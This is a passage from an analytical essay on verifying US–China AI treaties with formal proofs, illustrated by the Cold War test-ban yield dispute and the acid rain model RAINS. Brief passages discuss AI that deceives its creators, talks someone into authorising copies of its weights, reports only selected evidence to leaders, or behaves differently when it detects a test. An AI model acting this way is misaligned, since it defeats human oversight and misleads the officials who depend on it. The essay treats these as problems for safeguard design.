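Hard limits at chokepoints are probably enough for dangers that require a scarce machine and that negotiators can define by what the machine does. This category includes a synthesiser making smallpox but not a president acting on bad advice.

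### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some theorems seem to suggest that nobody could prove such limits. The best known dates from 1953, when the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program it might receive, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No program can check perfectly whether other programs obey the launch rule. For any program Q that has no connection to the missiles, one can build a new program that runs Q and then, if Q ever finishes, issues a release order without authorisation. The new program obeys the launch rule if and only if Q never finishes. A perfect checker for the launch rule could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

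A treaty can refuse any program submitted without a proof, so it doesn't need a perfect checker. Engineers are left to write programs they can prove safe. The release module's proof takes a paragraph because its designers made the module provable. The program built from Q would never get a certificate. Some harmless programs wouldn't either, and a state that wanted to use one would have to rewrite it. Rice's theorem explains why there will always be such cases, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program safe.

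The theorem also assumes computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ possible states, too many to check in practice.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that an AI system cannot be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once, though they define these terms more narrowly than the words suggest. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

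Their proof, adapted to the launch rule, would use a program that queries an AI verifier about whether the program itself obeys the rule. If the verifier returns yes, the program launches a missile without authorisation. Otherwise, it does nothing.

A verifier whose claims are always true cannot certify this program, because the program would then break the rule. Without certification the program does nothing, so it obeys the rule. Anyone who assumes that the verifier's claims are always true can therefore conclude that the program is compliant, but the verifier can never confirm it. Panigrahy and Sharan's own example concerns whether a program always finishes, and they expect the result to extend to other kinds of behaviour. A new verifier that could handle this program would fail on a similar program built to consult the new verifier.

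They also prove versions for graph problems of finite size and for systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers. They stress that these results cover worst cases and that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The results also do not show that human reasoning is superior in general, because the human's short proof depends on trusting the AI.

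For a treaty, the result means that no verifier can be infallible and also settle every question a person can. If a declared system can consult the verifier that is judging it, the verifier may have to decline to certify it. Two governments can accept such a refusal, since the declaring state can remove the self-reference and try again. The release module never consults a verifier, so it avoids this problem. A proof checker that rejects everything it cannot confirm is safe in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense, and it does not need to be an AGI.

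In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) also claims that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so the work may grow exponentially. This too is a worst-case result, and the work falls on whoever has to find the proof. Young further claims that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. That is a much greater difficulty for treaties, because a more powerful computer would not help. Young concludes that safety should rest on physically enforced limits that do not depend on the state of the software, which is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro recommend.

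### When proofs about parts cover the whole

Every command system has multiple modules, and engineers would prove them separately. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that this makes proofs much easier to find. If the number of candidate proofs doubles with each extra symbol, a 40-symbol proof has about a trillion candidates, while two 20-symbol proofs have about two million between them.

Proofs about the parts of a system combine into a proof about the whole only if each part guarantees everything that the next part assumes. Suppose a network connects the officials to the release module, and its engineers have proved that every message arrives once and unaltered, but not that messages arrive in order. An official authorises a launch at noon and cancels it a minute later, but the network delivers the cancellation first. The module has no authorisation to cancel yet, so it ignores the message.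 When the authorisation arrives, the module adds it to its list and will release a missile on request.

Both proofs are correct. The module's rule voids an authorisation if a cancellation arrives after it, but in this run the cancellation arrived first. The network's engineers never promised to deliver messages in order. The network could fix the fault by preserving the order, or the module could fix it by remembering the serial numbers of cancellations. The fault comes from how the two parts interact, so somebody has to examine them together to find it.

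Circular assumptions cause another problem. If each of two parts is proved to behave as long as the other does, both could misbehave without contradicting either proof. Engineers can avoid this by proving that each part behaves at the next step if the other has behaved at every step so far. Then, if both start correctly, neither can be the first to fail.

Bounding the probability that any of several parts fails is easier than calculating the probability that several safeguards fail together. If a system fails only when one of its 20 parts fails, and each part fails with probability at most one in a million per year, the system's probability of failure is at most 20 in a million per year, even if the failures are related. Two safeguards that each miss one fault in a thousand together miss only one in a million if their failures are independent, but possibly one in a thousand if both came from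 the same supplier.

The list of parts also has to be complete, but some parts of a nuclear command system are people, and nobody has a proof of how they will behave. Certifying each country's system separately also doesn't show that the two are safe together. Suppose each country's warning system treats an alert on the other side as a sign of attack. A false alarm in one country then raises the alert in both, and each country's officials see real evidence that the other is preparing to launch. Both countries could then launch while still meeting the certified condition that every release order follows a valid authorisation.

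### What rivals have said that could become a specification

Scientists and governments have published other texts that negotiators could use. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces the recommendations from their 2024 meeting in Venice and summarises the red lines they drew in Beijing earlier that year. Those red lines prohibit AI systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks.

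The ban on autonomous replication can take the same form as the launch rule, with a copy of the model's weights leaving a machine only after a valid authorisation from a designated person. It would have the same weakness, since the model might talk someone into authorising the copy. Self-improvement is harder to define, because negotiators would have to decide whether an AI that writes the training code for its successor is improving itself. Deception is harder still, because a system that is safe by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition never makes a false claim, yet it could mislead a leader by reporting only the sensors that show an attack.

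The Venice statement adds a threshold but gives no number for it. It says developers of advanced systems should submit a safety case to their own country's authorities, which is a structured argument that the design achieves a "low probability of harm". If one country's regulator accepts a risk of one in 10,000 a year and the other's accepts only one in a million, the same safety case could pass in the first country and fail in the second by a factor of 100. The scientists want states to recognise one another's frameworks, which would be difficult without a common number.

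The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 research agenda by scientists from several countries, including China and the United States, divides AI safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after deployment. "Control" there means monitoring a system and intervening when something goes wrong, whereas Biden and Xi used the word to mean a human making a decision.

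Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua University, comes closest to the idea of a certificate. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argues that mathematical proof can sometimes settle whether AI-written code behaves as claimed, and that cryptography can prove facts to an outsider without revealing the model's weights. Dong also complains that American institutions largely set the safety standards for American models, and that these standards also serve as industrial policy. If so, China is unlikely to accept a risk threshold from an American laboratory or regulator, and Washington would presumably object to a Chinese one. Dong wants scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere to decide together which capabilities to test and what evidence to require.

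The newest text is a proposal. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia and decides by consensus, so Russia could repeat its objection to undefined terms.

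| Text | Words that need a shared definition | Who would set the risk threshold | How the text could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima sentence (2024) | "human control", "decision" | Nobody needs to, because the rule allows no exceptions | A new statement by both leaders |
| IDAIS red lines, Beijing (2024) | "autonomously", "seek power", "deceive" | Nobody for a ban, though a test for each breach would need one | Further meetings of the scientists |
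| IDAIS recommendations, Venice (2024) | "harm", "low probability", "early-warning thresholds" | National authorities, perhaps with an international body | The body would regularly update a list of verified practices |
| Singapore Consensus (2025) | "trustworthy", "control" | Nobody, since it is a research agenda | A new edition by the scientists, without any government's consent |
| Dong (2026) | "deception", "manipulation", "most capable" | Scientists from several countries would choose the tests, but the red lines would stay disputed | Continuous, jointly designed verification |
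| Manchester Compact (proposed 2026) | "oversight", "incident", "independent" | Open, and subject to consensus in the G20 | Later G20 summits |

The United States and China may do best to define "incident" first, since they need a definition for the channel they have just agreed to set up. They could begin with breaches of narrow properties, such as a release order with no authorisation on record, and leave "loss of control" for later. They will also need to settle which programs count as AI. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", which could be read to include every system now in service or none of them.

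Dong argues that verification cannot be a one-off certificate because models change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test. This is true of models, but the release module need not change from year to year and cannot distinguish a test from a real order, so one proof would be enough for as long as its code stayed the same.

Definitions will need revising even when the software stays the same. Governments could keep the political sentence in the treaty and put the formal specification in an annex with an easier amendment procedure, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for technical changes to its annexes. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a similar arrangement in software, with a formal rule for who may change the other rules and by what vote. For two countries, the rule could require valid authorisations from both before a new version takes effect. Each new version would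 need a new proof, and the old module should stay in service until both sides had checked that proof.

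## When rivals had to share a model: underground nuclear tests and acid rain

The launch rule needs almost no world model, because software can count authorisations and release orders. But a certificate for a power grid or a laboratory depends on a scientific description of the world, and a treaty partner who rejects the description has no reason to rely on the proof. Governments met this problem twice in the later years of the Cold War. The United States judged Soviet nuclear tests with a formula fitted to its own test site, and spent most of a decade accusing the Soviet Union of cheating. In the same years, scientists from several countries built a computer model of acid rain, which governments from both halves of Europe later used to divide up pollution cuts.

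### Estimating a bomb's yield from abroad

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That is the energy of about 150,000 tons of TNT, or roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country had instruments on the other's test site, so each planned to rely mainly on distant seismometers.

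An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, describes how seismologists turn them into a magnitude, m:

m = log₁₀(A/T) + C.

A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, in nanometres, and T is the duration of one wave cycle, in seconds. C corrects for distance. Seismologists average the result over many stations. A wave ten times as large raises the result by one unit.

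To convert magnitude into yield, they need explosions whose yield they already know. The Americans had their own tests in Nevada and some French ones in the Sahara. For large explosions in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the formula

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25m − 4.95.

A 150-kiloton test in Nevada therefore has a magnitude of about 5.7. After the limit took effect in 1976, the largest Soviet tests reached magnitude 6.2. For that magnitude, the formula gives a yield of 10^(1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95) = 10^2.80, or about 630 kilotons, more than four times the limit.

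The formula is based on Nevada's geology. Plate movements have left hot, perhaps partly molten rock beneath the Nevada site, and it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude there. Seismologists correct for this by subtracting a number, called the bias, from the magnitude before they apply the formula. With a bias of 0.45, a magnitude of 6.2 becomes 5.75. The logarithm of the yield is then 1.25 × 5.75 − 4.95, or 2.24, which corresponds to about 173 kilotons.

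| Bias subtracted | Corrected magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.20 | 631 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 6.00 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 5.85 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 5.75 | 173 kilotons |

Each extra 0.1 of bias lowers the yield estimate by a quarter. The American government had known since the 1960s that the estimate needed some correction. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton bomb called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons (van der Vink and Paine, 1993, *The Politics of Verification*). That error corresponds to a bias of about 0.46.

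### Half a correction

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force began to report Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. Jimmy Carter's administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a bias correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

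According to Evernden and Marsh, the government used a correction of 0.2 when the evidence at the time supported 0.40 or more. If the true bias was 0.45, a correction of 0.2 roughly doubled every estimate. A Soviet test at exactly 150 kilotons would have been estimated at about 310, and any test above about 73 kilotons would have seemed to break the treaty. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

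Both sides of the American argument thought the correction was political. Evernden and Marsh complained that officials had made it too small without giving reasons. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow over tests that had appeared to yield 300 kilotons.

Surface waves offered a way to settle the question because they travel near the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada, so one formula works for hard rock at any site. Without a correction, P waves gave yields for Soviet tests three to four times as large as surface waves did. The two methods agreed if the bias was about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk and 0.35 for the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya. Even then, Evernden and Marsh got an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest Semipalatinsk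 tests, and thought that rock properties or small errors in the curves might explain the excess. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues, whose results the Office of Technology Assessment reproduces, used a bias of 0.35 with their own calibration and got an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest. The evidence was consistent with Soviet compliance but not precise enough to rule out a small excess.

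Officials also confused bias with random error. The government put the uncertainty of its method at a factor of two, so 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons could therefore have a true yield as high as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less fewer than one time in 40, and at 600 or more just as often. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less about one time in five, but the chance of five such tests all being measured that low is less than one in 2,000.

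Repeated tests average out random error but not bias. The wrong correction inflated the estimated yield of every Soviet test by the same factor, so each new test made the false charge look better supported. When the Office of Technology Assessment's experts applied the same method to both countries' tests, about as many American tests as Soviet ones appeared to exceed the limit.

The treaty required each country, on ratification, to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, which would have corrected the bias directly. But the US Senate withheld its consent, partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests, and without ratification the countries did not exchange the data until June 1988. The Office of Technology Assessment also reported that many experts doubted the exchange's value, because the treaty gave neither side an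 independent way to check the yields the other declared.

### Measuring each other's bombs

Ronald Reagan's administration preferred CORRTEX, a method in which engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and engineers estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The administration said that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons, and called it a direct measurement.

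CORRTEX relies on a model too. Analysts fit the cable data to a formula derived from American tests, and they need experience of the local rock to know which few milliseconds of data to use. For one 62-kiloton American test in granite, a broad time window gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons and a narrower one gave 60. A one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a bomb near the treaty limit.

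In 1987 American and Soviet weapons scientists joined the diplomats in Geneva, and the two governments decided to settle the matter by experiment. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, their foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1988. Each country would explode a bomb at its own test site while the other's scientists measured the yield there.

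The Americans tested first, in Nevada on 17 August 1988. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured the yield at between 155 and 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that Soviet seismometers, a type of instrument the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140. An American official insisted that the test was clearly below the limit. He was probably right, since a method with an error of up to 30 per cent will sometimes give 160 kilotons for a lawful test. American officials had been much less tolerant of high readings of Soviet tests.

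The Soviet test followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The White House said that day that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone, using curves that seismologists had drawn up before the explosion.

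In the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, an American official said the United States had never before seen Soviet yields, or geological data like the rock cores it had brought back. In its annual report on Soviet compliance in February 1990, the US government stopped calling violations "likely" and said only that past evidence "suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The two sides finished new verification protocols, and on 25 September 1990 the Senate unanimously consented to ratifying the treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev had signed sixteen years earlier.

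The experiment does not deserve all the credit, because Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy and his country had already let American scientists set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk. Van der Vink and Paine also argue that the dispute was never mainly about seismology. They say the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing and used doubts about verification to put off a complete ban. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that officials who opposed a ban liked CORRTEX because it is useless for finding secret tests, so debating it used up time. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which campaigned for a ban, but the government's conduct supports the argument. In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal for 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union while criticising seismologists for lacking data from there.

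A state that wants to reject certificates could do the same with a world model. It could insist on a cautious correction, refuse the experiment that would test it, and then cite the uncertainty as a reason for distrust.

### A model of acid rain

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and other gases from power stations, vehicles and farms dissolve in cloud droplets. By the 1980s it had killed the fish in thousands of lakes in the northern hemisphere and damaged forests far from any factory. Winds carry the gases across borders, so no European country could solve the problem alone. In 1985 a group of governments agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent each. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they did so without an integrated model.

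The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, funded jointly by scientific organisations in the East and the West, began work on RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation) in 1983. *Acidification in Europe*, an early account by Alcamo, Amann and colleagues, describes a set of linked models that ran on a personal computer. One calculated each country's emissions and another the cost of reducing them. A third traced where the wind carried the sulphur, and others estimated its effects on forest soils, groundwater and lakes.

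Negotiators could use RAINS to calculate the emissions and damage that would follow from a set of policies, up to 40 years ahead, or to search for the cheapest set of cuts that would meet a target. They expressed the target in terms of critical loads, the amounts of acid that ecosystems can receive each year without long-term damage. Limestone soils neutralise acid and have high critical loads, while granite soils have low ones.

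A small example shows why the model changed the negotiations. Suppose countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur, and every unit costs the same to remove. The wind carries 40 per cent of A's sulphur and 10 per cent of B's to a forest, so the forest receives 50 units. Its critical load is 26. If both cut equally, each has to remove 48 units, or 96 in total. If A alone cuts 60 units, the forest receives 16 from A and 10 from B, which meets the target for less than two-thirds of the cost.

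The cheaper plan depends more on the model. Suppose the true shares are 30 per cent from A and 20 per cent from B.

| Plan | Units removed | Forest receives, if the model is right | Forest receives, if the shares are 30 and 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cut 48 per cent | 96 | 26 | 26 |
| A cuts 60 per cent, B nothing | 60 | 26 | 32 |

Equal cuts still protect the forest, but the targeted plan fails. B gains from the error because it pays nothing, so A would not accept a wind model that B's government wrote.

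### Why governments accepted it

*How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) attributes the trust in RAINS to several decisions by IIASA. Its researchers came from many countries, so nobody could dismiss the results as Russian or Swedish. National experts checked the input data in long bilateral sessions, and IIASA put the data online. After a few hours of training, negotiators could run the model themselves and see how a proposal would affect their own country. Hordijk and Amann both led the project at different times, so they are not neutral, but the negotiating record supports their account.

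The negotiators first planned to replace the 1985 agreement with a uniform 60 per cent cut. In 1992 they asked IIASA to analyse several alternatives. Under one of them, the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than their critical load would fall from 30 per cent in 1990 to 7 per cent. With minor changes, this alternative became the basis of the protocol signed in Oslo in June 1994. Each country took on a different obligation, and Hordijk and Amann estimate that the plan saved several billion euros a year compared with equal cuts. The United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1994) lists 28 signatories and 29 parties, and the protocol entered into force in 1998.

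The model did not settle how to share the burden. In the example, A can reasonably complain that it pays for everything while B's factories gain an advantage. In *GAINS Model Principles and Applications*, a list of lessons from this work, the IIASA modeller Klimont observes that governments have accepted cost-effectiveness but will always weigh it against fairness. Countries that came late to the subject, such as Spain, had less say in framing the problem than those that already had the technology and expertise. Hordijk and Amann add that no model can determine whether protecting forests matters more than protecting people from ozone.

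Governments also treated the science as unfinished. The protocol's preamble says that they should take new knowledge into account when they review their obligations. *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe* (Suutari, Amann and colleagues, 2001) analysed the uncertainty in two RAINS scenarios. The convention's parties have kept reviewing the model's successor, GAINS, which also covers greenhouse gases. The convention's modelling task force, TFIAM, found GAINS fit for most of the topics in a new round of negotiations, but modellers were still improving its treatment of ozone chemistry (*Chairs report*, 2025). TFIAM's 2026 *Chairs report* confirmed that the updated version was suitable.

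### Who holds which part of the model

In the dispute over nuclear tests, the United States kept the constants in its official formula secret, so the Soviet Union could not check the calculation behind the accusation. The Soviet Union kept its test yields secret, so American seismologists could not calibrate the formula. In the acid rain talks, by contrast, every government could run the whole model and see the data the others had supplied.

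The comparison favours building the model jointly, but the acid rain talks were an easier case. Sulphur emissions were not a military secret, and the negotiators used RAINS to choose obligations, not to judge compliance. A country that made its agreed cut had kept its promise, even if the model was wrong about where the sulphur fell. With nuclear tests, an error in the seismic formula could make a legal test look illegal, or the reverse. An error in the world model behind a certificate can similarly make a dangerous system pass or a safe one fail.

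A cautious model can also lead to false accusations. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to overestimate dangers where feasible, which is sensible for a company certifying its own product. The Air Force panel similarly chose a correction that would not underestimate Soviet yields, and it made a lawful test look like a violation. The checking state could accept that a cautious model will reject some safe systems, and agree in advance that a failed proof leads to a joint measurement before anyone alleges a breach.

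### How model errors accumulate

Even a small chance of model error, ε, at each step weakens a long guarantee, because the minimum probability that it holds over n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.0001, that minimum falls to about 37 per cent after 10,000 steps, or about 11 hours for a grid controller that acts every four seconds.

To keep such a guarantee at 99.9 per cent for a year, ε would have to be below about one in 8 billion. Two states could not establish that by watching the grid, because an observer needs about 3/ε steps without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below ε. At one in 8 billion, that would take some 3,000 years. The states would need a model that assumes little, for example only that no disturbance exceeds a generous limit, and engineering evidence that larger disturbances almost never happen. The grid controller whose proof assumed too small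 a disturbance shows what can go wrong if the limit is too low.

The formula gives a minimum, and the real probability may be much higher if errors occur together. A biased model is the extreme case. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the model contains a mistake like the one about Nevada's rock, and no other error is possible. The guarantee then has a 99 per cent chance of holding, whether the system runs for an hour or a year. But every certificate that uses the model shares the same 1 per cent risk, so a hundred valid certificates are no more reassuring than one. One good joint experiment may expose such a mistake, whereas measuring rare random errors may take years of observation.

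An AI system can also make the error rate worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of AI systems that plan with learned models, explain that a planner tends to favour actions whose outcomes its model predicts too optimistically. If a model is wrong about one action in 10,000, a planner that picks the most promising of thousands of actions may choose one the model is wrong about far more often than that. If two states measured ε during ordinary operation, their value would therefore be too low for an AI that searches through many actions. They would have to measure it on the actions the AI selects.

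### What two states could test together

Physical systems that both sides can measure are the best candidates for joint testing. Suppose two countries share a power grid and disagree about how far the frequency falls when a large power station stops. Each could publish a commitment to its prediction, so that neither could change its prediction after seeing the result. The operators would then disconnect a station of known size at an agreed time. Both sides would record the frequency with their own instruments and open the commitments.

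The same procedure would suit measuring a data centre's electricity use during a known training run, or testing whether a given protein binds to a human cell. In each case both sides can repeat the measurement, and the result should not depend on whether a rival is watching.

A calibration is reliable only for conditions like those of the test. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a calibration shot might be valid for only a limited area around it, because rock varies from place to place. Similarly, testing a grid model on a mild day with plenty of spare power gives little evidence of its accuracy on a freezing evening when three power stations fail. The nuclear powers could explode bombs close to 150 kilotons, the range they disagreed about, but no government will black out a city to test a rival's grid model. For extreme conditions, two states would have to rely on simulations,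 records of past failures and tests of individual components.

Those records are often secret because they show a grid's weak points. A zero-knowledge proof could establish that no recorded disturbance exceeds the agreed limit, but not that the declaring state had included every failure. The calibration yields in the 1974 treaty had the same weakness until each side could measure a test for itself. Where on-site measurement is possible, it is better than a proof about data that only one side has seen.

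Some secrets would have to stay out of the model. The two navies with autonomous patrol boats, for example, would not test their best jammers in front of each other. They could agree on a maximum jamming strength higher than either admits to having, and state in the treaty that the guarantee does not apply above it.

Data that rivals have exchanged may remain hidden from everyone else. The Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of five past tests as part of ratification. Van der Vink and Paine report that the US government refused to publish these yields, or that of the joint test at Semipalatinsk, although Moscow had agreed to publication. Independent seismologists had to work with four yields from a Soviet journal, which they compared with seismic readings from Norway. If only two governments can see the data behind an AI world model, they will have to rely on their own scientists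 to find its mistakes.

### Why people are the hardest part

The joint tests could establish a constant for the rock beneath Kazakhstan because it transmits seismic waves in the same way whatever formula an American analyst uses. No experiment can do this for people, who change their behaviour when they learn about a system, as drivers may do around autonomous cars, and may change it again when they learn what a model predicts. A joint trial of how officers respond to an AI adviser would also differ from a crisis in the most important respects, because the officers would know that nobody was about to die.

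The largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk grew markedly about two years after the test ban treaty's yield limit took effect. Some American analysts reasoned that the Soviets had tested up to the limit at first and so must have exceeded it afterwards. Others replied that the site had shown a similar pattern before the treaty, or that the Soviets had moved their larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya. Seismic data could not show which account was right, because the accounts concerned Soviet intentions.

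RAINS largely avoided having to predict what people would do. It calculated the consequences of whatever economic activity and pollution policy a negotiator entered, so the negotiator could examine several possible futures without predicting which one people would choose. A safety proof can do something similar by covering a whole set of human responses, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. This works when the set is small. For example, a proof can cover every button an operator could press at a grid control panel. The approach is much less promising for an AI system that talks to millions of people, because everything they might do includes causing disasters, and the proof would fail.

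Two states should therefore avoid modelling human behaviour wherever they can. They could prove that a DNA synthesiser makes only approved sequences without modelling its customers, but to prove that an AI adviser never leads a minister into a bad decision, they would have to model how the minister responds to advice.

### A shared model with a history

A model that rivals build together will change for years, as RAINS did, and each side needs to know what the other has changed. Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme proposes tools that could help. Models, specifications and proofs would be stored in a database with version control, which programmers use to record every change to their code and work on several versions at once. Each user would keep a copy and merge changes later. If two changes conflicted, the software would identify the constraint they violated. It would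 also keep abandoned versions so that reviewers could trace where a choice came from.

ARIA designed these tools for teams of people and AI agents working on the same side, but they would suit rivals too. Each government could run its own copy on its own machines. If they disagreed about a number, they could keep a branch of the model for each value and demand a proof that holds in both. Such a record would have shown who set the seismic bias at 0.2 in 1977, on what date and why, and it would have let Soviet scientists recalculate every accusation with 0.45.

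Ammann's thesis also notes that as machines do more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions that people have to audit. It calls for software that shows reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A checking state would want to run its own version of that software, since one supplied by the declaring state could leave out unfavourable cases.

Version control would show who changed an assumption, but not whether the change was right. Without a test at Semipalatinsk, the two branches for the seismic bias could have stayed open indefinitely. A treaty could therefore set a deadline and an experiment for each disputed branch, and require the more cautious value in the meantime. Where no experiment is possible, both branches would have to stay.

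A shared model also becomes harder to check as it grows. Hordijk and Amann found that as RAINS covered more pollutants, national experts needed more time and commitment to understand it and check its data. AI systems can now extend a formal model much faster than people can read it, and a country with fewer experts or weaker AI would approve changes it had not understood. If both governments had to approve each change, as they would new versions of the launch rule, the shared model would grow only as fast as the slower side could check it.

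## Plans for verifying AI treaties: is the certified system the one running?

Even when two governments accept the same world model, a proof covers only the system the declaring state submitted. The checking state also has to know that the declaring state is using this system and isn't secretly running another. Researchers who plan how to verify AI treaties have worked mostly on these two problems and much less on proofs of safety.

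### What the plans would check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into four parts:

- The declared models and outputs came about in the way the state claims.
- Those models have the properties that the treaty requires.
- Known data centres are not doing large amounts of undeclared work.
- No large data centre or collection of AI chips is hidden.

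A proof certificate would help only with the second part. Baker and colleagues would check required properties there mainly by testing, for instance, whether a model gives people better access to weapons of mass destruction. They leave open which technical rules would make AI safe.

They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four parts. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use separate devices that record the chips' data traffic or power use. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They say that governments could begin the last three with relatively little preparation, but that a state could probably evade the hardware layers until research has advanced a good deal.

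A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. Suppose inspectors would detect a swapped model 99 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent of the time. A careful cheat would then hide a data centre, and a perfect safety proof for the declared model would not change the 30 per cent risk of being caught.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how two states could locate each other's AI chips, confirm that known chips are not doing a large training run, and check that a safety test was run on the right model. They suggest that research on "Provably Safe AI" might one day make it possible to prove that a model follows agreed rules, such as never launching a first strike. They call the technology immature and note that it would still require evidence that the deployed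 model is the one the developer trained. They expect most of their other methods to need years of research, though physical inspections could start at once.

Both authors wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published a draft international agreement in 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and verifies the limits by tracking chips and checking their use. Such a treaty would not have to judge whether the largest models are safe, as certificates are meant to do, because it would stop those models from being built. The 2025 Oxford Martin report by Harack and colleagues also relies on accounting for hardware, but it focuses more on ways to show compliance without revealing anything else, and certificates would be one such method.

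### Recomputing the commitment

The simplest way to tie a certificate to a running system is to recompute the commitment each time the system starts and compare it with the value in the certificate. If a navy has a robustness certificate for a network that recognises ships, for example, a program would run this check each time the navy loads the network.

Comparing a machine's weights with the certified ones takes almost no resources, but someone has to run the program. If the declaring state runs it, the state can check the certified weights and then load others. If an inspector runs it, the inspector learns only which weights were in the machine during the visit. Scher and Thiergart therefore say the method works without special hardware but is easier to fake.

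Routine updates are another difficulty. Developers often change a model after outside evaluators test it and before releasing it, and after any change the released model no longer exactly matches the tested one. Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-proof log that could show that one model differs only slightly from another. That may be good enough for test results, but a robustness proof holds only for the exact weights it covers. A gatekeeper is easier to track because its code can stay the same while the AI behind it changes.

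### Proving that an output came from the committed model

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular output came from the committed weights. If the certificate establishes that those weights have some property, then the checking state can verify that the output came from a network with that property without trusting the computer that ran it.

A few years ago this took too much computing time to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) reported that one system needed about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token (a word or piece of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. Another took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, which works out to about 18 days for a reply of 2,000 tokens.

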